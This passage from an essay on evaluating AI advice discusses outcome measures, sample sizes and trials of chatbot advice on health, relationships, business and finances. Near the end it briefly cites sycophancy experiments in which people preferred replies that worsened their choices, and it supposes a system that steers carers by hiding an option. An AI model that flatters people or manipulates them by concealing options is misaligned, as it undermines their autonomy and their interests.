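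Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. Suppose a trial gives answer A to 1,500 carers in roughly Mara's position and answer B to another 1,500, with these invented results.

| Six months later | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average savings spent | £2,500 | £7,000 |
| Parents who fell again | 38% | 31% |
| Siblings' care per week | 6 hours | 2 hours |
| Carers who would choose the same again | 71% | 73% |

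A was better for the carers' finances, B was better for the parents and siblings, and the carers were about equally content. The data can't show how much it is worth spending to prevent a fall, so an evaluator who makes savings the main outcome has favoured A before the trial begins. Registering the main outcome in advance stops researchers from picking a flattering one later, but it doesn't make the choice right. Evaluators could instead ask each carer beforehand what she most wants to protect, and then measure that.

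The second and third rows concern people who never asked for advice. Mara may not know, or may underestimate, how many hours her sibling spends on their father, so the evaluator should ask the sibling directly. But results for members of the same family are connected, so 3,000 families count as 3,000 independent observations, no matter how many relatives answer.

The length of follow-up can also change which answer looks better. After two weeks, most carers would still feel relieved or anxious about having decided. Six months is long enough to cover the whole trial period in answer B, but too short to show whether people who took leave recovered their careers. A longer study loses more participants, and the developer may replace the system before the results arrive.

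### How many people a trial needs

Advice is only one influence on how someone's next few months go, so its average effect is likely to be small. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages, in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 15.7/*d*².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of useless advice would have a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting an effect of size *d* if it exists.

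| Effect (*d*) | Points on a scale with a standard deviation of 20 | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | about 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 4 | about 390 |
| 0.3 | 6 | about 175 |

A trial needs more people when some of them don't follow the advice. If advice raises the well-being of those who follow it by 0.3 standard deviations but only 60% follow it, the average effect falls to 0.18 and the trial needs about 485 people per group instead of 175. Measuring well-being both before and after the advice, and adjusting for the first score, roughly halves the number of people needed if the two scores correlate at 0.7.

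To find out whether advice works better for one half of the participants than for the other, a trial needs about four times as many people as it would to detect an average effect of the same size.

### The AI Security Institute's trial

The largest trial described here comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most of them chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

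The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Eight covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, whether they asked for concrete actions, and whether the model had the person's questionnaire answers. In the ninth, the control, people talked to the chatbot about their hobbies. Participants answered questions about mood and well-being before the chat, right after it, and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% of them returned.

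By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot also made suggestions. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two choices made no detectable difference. People followed advice about equally often whether the stakes were low or high. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

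These figures rely on people's own reports, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The gap between the groups is also hard to interpret because people who chatted about personal problems received more suggestions than people who chatted about hobbies, and so had more chances to follow one.

A second model, trained on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked each of GPT-4o's replies, and the system replaced any that it flagged before the participant saw them. The researchers later read the flagged replies, and those they judged potentially harmful made up 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. These figures exclude any harmful replies the filter missed, and the trial can't show how people would have fared without the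 filter.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. The gap was 0.09 points on a score that combined ten questionnaires. Two to three weeks later it was 0.02 points, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. People whose advice drew on personal information later scored 0.05 points higher than those whose advice did not, but this only brought them level with the control group.

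The researchers also checked whether individuals were harmed even though the average was stable. In each condition, about 6–8% of participants moved into the clinical range for depression or anxiety or became noticeably worse. The rates were similar after advice and after hobby chats.

People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true of people who followed suggestions about their hobbies, perhaps only because motivated people tend to do better. Without the control group, an evaluator could easily have credited the advice with the improvement.

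### Other explanations for the well-being result

One explanation is that 20 minutes was too little. A single conversation may help Mara ask for leave, but few people would expect it to improve her general well-being weeks later. Longer use might do more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 486 American students who either used a well-being app with an AI chatbot for six weeks or joined a waiting list. By the end, app users' positive mood was 0.33 standard deviations higher, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

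That trial can't settle the question, because its control group got nothing new. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may have come from regular attention or from expecting the app to help. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes the app, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it.

The outcome measures may have been too general. Most of the questionnaires in the AI Security Institute's trial measured mood, anxiety, stress and satisfaction with life. If good advice led Mara to start a difficult conversation with her sibling, her mood might get worse for a few weeks while her father's care improved. A question about the problem she had brought to the chatbot would be more likely to detect that improvement. The researchers also asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better, and the answers were again much the same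 in both groups, but that question would not show whether Mara's father was safer.

It is also possible that both conversations helped. Talking about a hobby with an attentive listener is pleasant, and more than half of the control group acted on what the chatbot suggested. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that skipped the chat. But Luettgau and colleagues report that well-being had returned to roughly its starting level by the follow-up, so any shared benefit had probably faded.

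The first two explanations seem more plausible than the third. A trial could test all three if it included several conversations, measured an outcome tied to each person's own problem, and compared three groups (advice, chat about hobbies, and no chat). For now, the result shows that a high rate of following advice is poor evidence that the advice helps.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers analysed data from the 992 people who finished. The chatbot had no personal information about one group, summaries of earlier chats with another, and the third group's answers to a long questionnaire.

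Most changes came from repeated use, not personalisation. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made people less willing to take advice at first, by 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. This seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's finding that personal information made people more likely to follow advice, but that trial asked people weeks later what they had done. The memory group's chatbot also had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions on how to personalise may have caused that group's lower willingness.

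To measure over-reliance, the researchers gave participants AI suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of them impossible. People who had used a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants did. This is only indirect evidence about advice, since someone who rejects an impossible use for an object may still accept plausible but bad advice about a parent. Personalisation also had no detectable effect on regret or on self-efficacy, people's confidence in their ability to cope. The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

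Participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those in the questionnaire group did not. If chatbots cause this, Mara's sibling could lose influence over the decision without appearing in the evaluation. But every participant used AI, so the trial can't show whether their comfort would have fallen without it.

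The results include no general measure of well-being and don't show whether anyone's relationships improved. The trial is therefore better evidence of how people come to see an AI adviser than of whether its advice is good for them.

### When people use good answers badly

Two other trials used outcomes that depend less on how participants feel. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient in a medical scenario. They had to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each of the ten scenarios, so these decisions, unlike open-ended advice, could be marked right or wrong.

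Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The others used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the best course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

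People given access to a model chose the right course of action no more often than the control group. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high.

The transcripts show that the models' knowledge was lost at two points. First, the models named a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Second, people often left the right condition out of their final answer even after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

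The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

These participants were playing a role, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more carefully. The models are also old. Still, Mara could miss out on good advice in the same two ways. She might not mention her savings, or she might read a reply that recommends unpaid leave and remember only that it mentioned moving in.

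### The same advice with different results

Running a small business involves many open-ended decisions, and profits are a fairly concrete outcome to measure. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave 322 of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant that answered through WhatsApp. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, the assistant gave three to five recommendations for each question, and the control group got standard business guides from the International Labour Organization.

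The researchers surveyed the entrepreneurs about revenue and profit three times before the trial and four times after it began. The assistant had no detectable average effect. However, entrepreneurs whose businesses started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those above the median may have done over 15% better. The evidence of harm to the weaker businesses is stronger (p = 0.02 after correction for multiple tests) than the evidence of benefit to the stronger ones (p = 0.09).

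Owners of weaker and stronger businesses asked similar questions and got similar answers, but acted on different parts of the advice. Owners of weaker businesses were more likely to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or buying advertising, which can reduce profits without fixing the underlying problem. Owners of stronger businesses more often chose changes that suited their situation. One used the assistant to plan for power cuts, and another added gaming accessories to an internet café.

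Owners reported their own business results, and the last surveys took place within about three months of the start, too early to show benefits that take longer to appear. The trial also split a fairly small sample into two groups, although repeated surveys and data from before the trial made the comparison more precise than one would expect from the number of businesses.

A list that mixes good and bad suggestions may help a person who can tell them apart and harm someone who can't, so its effect depends on who reads it. With answer D, for example, an experienced social worker might pick out the six-month trial at once, while Mara might pick resignation because it comes first. An evaluator should therefore decide in advance which groups to compare, and recruit enough people from each.

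### Simulating a lifetime

Some advice takes decades to show its effects, and no trial of a current model can wait that long. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, who work at MIT and Stanford, simulated the results instead. They asked 1,000 US adults to write to an AI adviser about their finances, their spending and their investments, and kept the messages of 952. They then followed 1,000 simulated people from age 22, with the same steps for each year of life:

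1. Record the person's age, job status, income and savings. One example is a 26-year-old with an income of $68,810 and savings of $24,380.
2. Pick a message from a real person of similar age, income and job status, and replace its figures with those of the simulated person.
3. Send it to GPT-5.2 and have a second model turn the advice into amounts. The 26-year-old spends $44,378, adds $5,400 to bonds and puts $12,445 into a broad share fund.
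4. Draw random events for the year, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in share prices, and start again with the new figures.

The researchers compared the results with an economic model of how a person should save and invest over a lifetime. Leaving out details such as the risk of death, this model chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

Σ *β*ᵗ *cₜ*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

where *cₜ* is spending in year *t*. The discount factor *β* sets how much next year counts relative to this year, and *γ* sets how much the person dislikes risk. With a *γ* of 5.3, for instance, someone would give up an even chance of spending $40,000 or $60,000 for a certain $45,300 or so.

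*What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026) found that GPT-5.2's advice broadly matched the model. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 by age 30, whereas around 40% of the people who wrote the messages had less than that. The simulated people also held diversified shares and reduced these holdings after about age 45.

The details matched less well. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice was to cut spending by a similar share, even if they had plenty saved. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, which draws savings down more slowly than the model prescribes. The *β* that best explains the advice is 1.034, which means valuing spending next year 3.4% more than the same amount of spending now, whereas economists normally assume that people value it less. When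 the researchers wrote a detailed, structured message themselves, *β* fell to 0.99 and spending became steadier.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on assuming that people follow the advice every year. A third of the respondents held no shares. Following the advice once would raise the proportion of shareholders by only 5 to 10 percentage points, while following it for life would make almost everyone a shareholder. Choukhmane and colleagues say that they estimate the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it. The Kenyan and medical trials show how much these two effects can differ.

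The economic model also depends on assumptions about what makes a life go well. In it, people are better off when their spending is steady, but not when they enjoy their job or spend time with a parent. The model also leaves out housing, insurance and debt. Even within the model, more money is not always better. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that simulated people who used messages from AI novices had almost $100,000 less at 60 than those who used messages from experienced users. But if the advice makes people save too much, as the high *β* suggests, some of that gap may be money that the second group should have spent earlier.

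In Mara's case, such a simulation would almost certainly rate A above B, because it would include the lost salary but not the value of the months with her father. An evaluator can at least calculate how much that time would have to be worth to her for B to be the better choice. If B would leave her £6,000 poorer than A after six months, living with her father would have to be worth more than £1,000 a month. She may be unable to name an exact figure but still be sure whether it is higher or lower than that.

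### Whether other scores predict outcomes

Rubrics, panels and votes would be much more useful if the advice they scored highly reliably improved people's lives. There is little direct evidence on whether it does, and little of that evidence is encouraging.

Bean and colleagues compared the three models' results on medical exam questions with how people did when they used the same models. The exam results were higher in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, and largely uncorrelated with the results of real users. Simulated users did better than people, varied less, and predicted people's results only weakly. The exam comparison shows that a model's knowledge alone predicts little about what users will do. It doesn't show that a good rubric for advice would fail too, because exam questions have answer keys.

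High marks from experts may not be enough either. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes an AI tool that Kenyan clinics used in almost 1,500 patient visits. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, so a panel marking it against them would have given it nearly full marks. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggested changes to their notes. When they did act on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one.

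Luettgau and colleagues asked people to rate how concrete, safe and valuable the advice they received was, and none of these ratings predicted whether they would follow it. Their stated intention to follow the advice did, as did finding it surprising. In the sycophancy experiments, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, so worse advice may sometimes get higher preference scores.

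None of these studies scored open-ended replies by rubric, panel and vote and then tracked the people who received them. In a direct test, an evaluator could recruit carers with real decisions to make and have a system write two replies to each one. A panel would confirm that both replies are acceptable, and the evaluator would score them with a rubric to see which is better. Each carer would then get one of the two at random. If those who got the higher-scoring reply do no better six months later, either the rubric measures something that doesn't affect carers' lives or the difference is too small for the trial to detect. With 1,570 people per group, the trial would probably detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

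Comparing average scores and outcomes across whole systems would be less informative. With only ten systems, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. And as the results for the Kenyan entrepreneurs showed, a score for the reply alone can't predict the result for each person, because the result depends partly on who reads it.

### What outcome studies reward and miss

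Advice does well in outcome studies when people can use it. A Berlin rater would give a low mark to the short reply telling Mara not to resign and to ask for six months' leave, but the reply might do very well in a trial because she would remember it and know what to do first. A thorough plan would do badly if she abandoned it after a week.

Outcomes also depend on luck. Random assignment evens out personal luck between large groups, but it can't remove luck that a whole group shares. In a year when share prices rise by 20%, people advised to buy shares will finish richer than people advised to hold cash, however many take part. If employers are short of staff during the trial, quitting a job will look safer than it usually is. The only reliable way to guard against this is to repeat the trial in different years and places.

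Trials also give an advantage to goals that are easy to measure, such as saving money or preventing falls, over goals like preserving a father's dignity in his own home. If developers train their systems to improve trial results, the advice may increasingly favour the outcomes that trials record.

A good result doesn't show that a system respected the person's autonomy. Two systems might lead equal numbers of carers to choose answer B, one by explaining the options and the other by hiding A. The carers would fare equally well on every measure in the trial, but only the first system let them decide. A good result also doesn't show that the system's reasons were sound. If a reply recommends B because it wrongly assumes £18,000 will last Mara ten years, she may still have a good six months, but the system will give the next person the same false figure.

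Rare disasters are the hardest to detect. If a group of 1,570 people suffers none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.9 per thousand people who take the advice. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one disaster per thousand people to two.

Ethics also limits which answers evaluators can test. They can run a trial comparing A with B, but they can't responsibly assign 1,500 carers at random to receive answer C and then count how many regret resigning. They have to reject C on other grounds, or learn about its effects from people who have already followed such advice.
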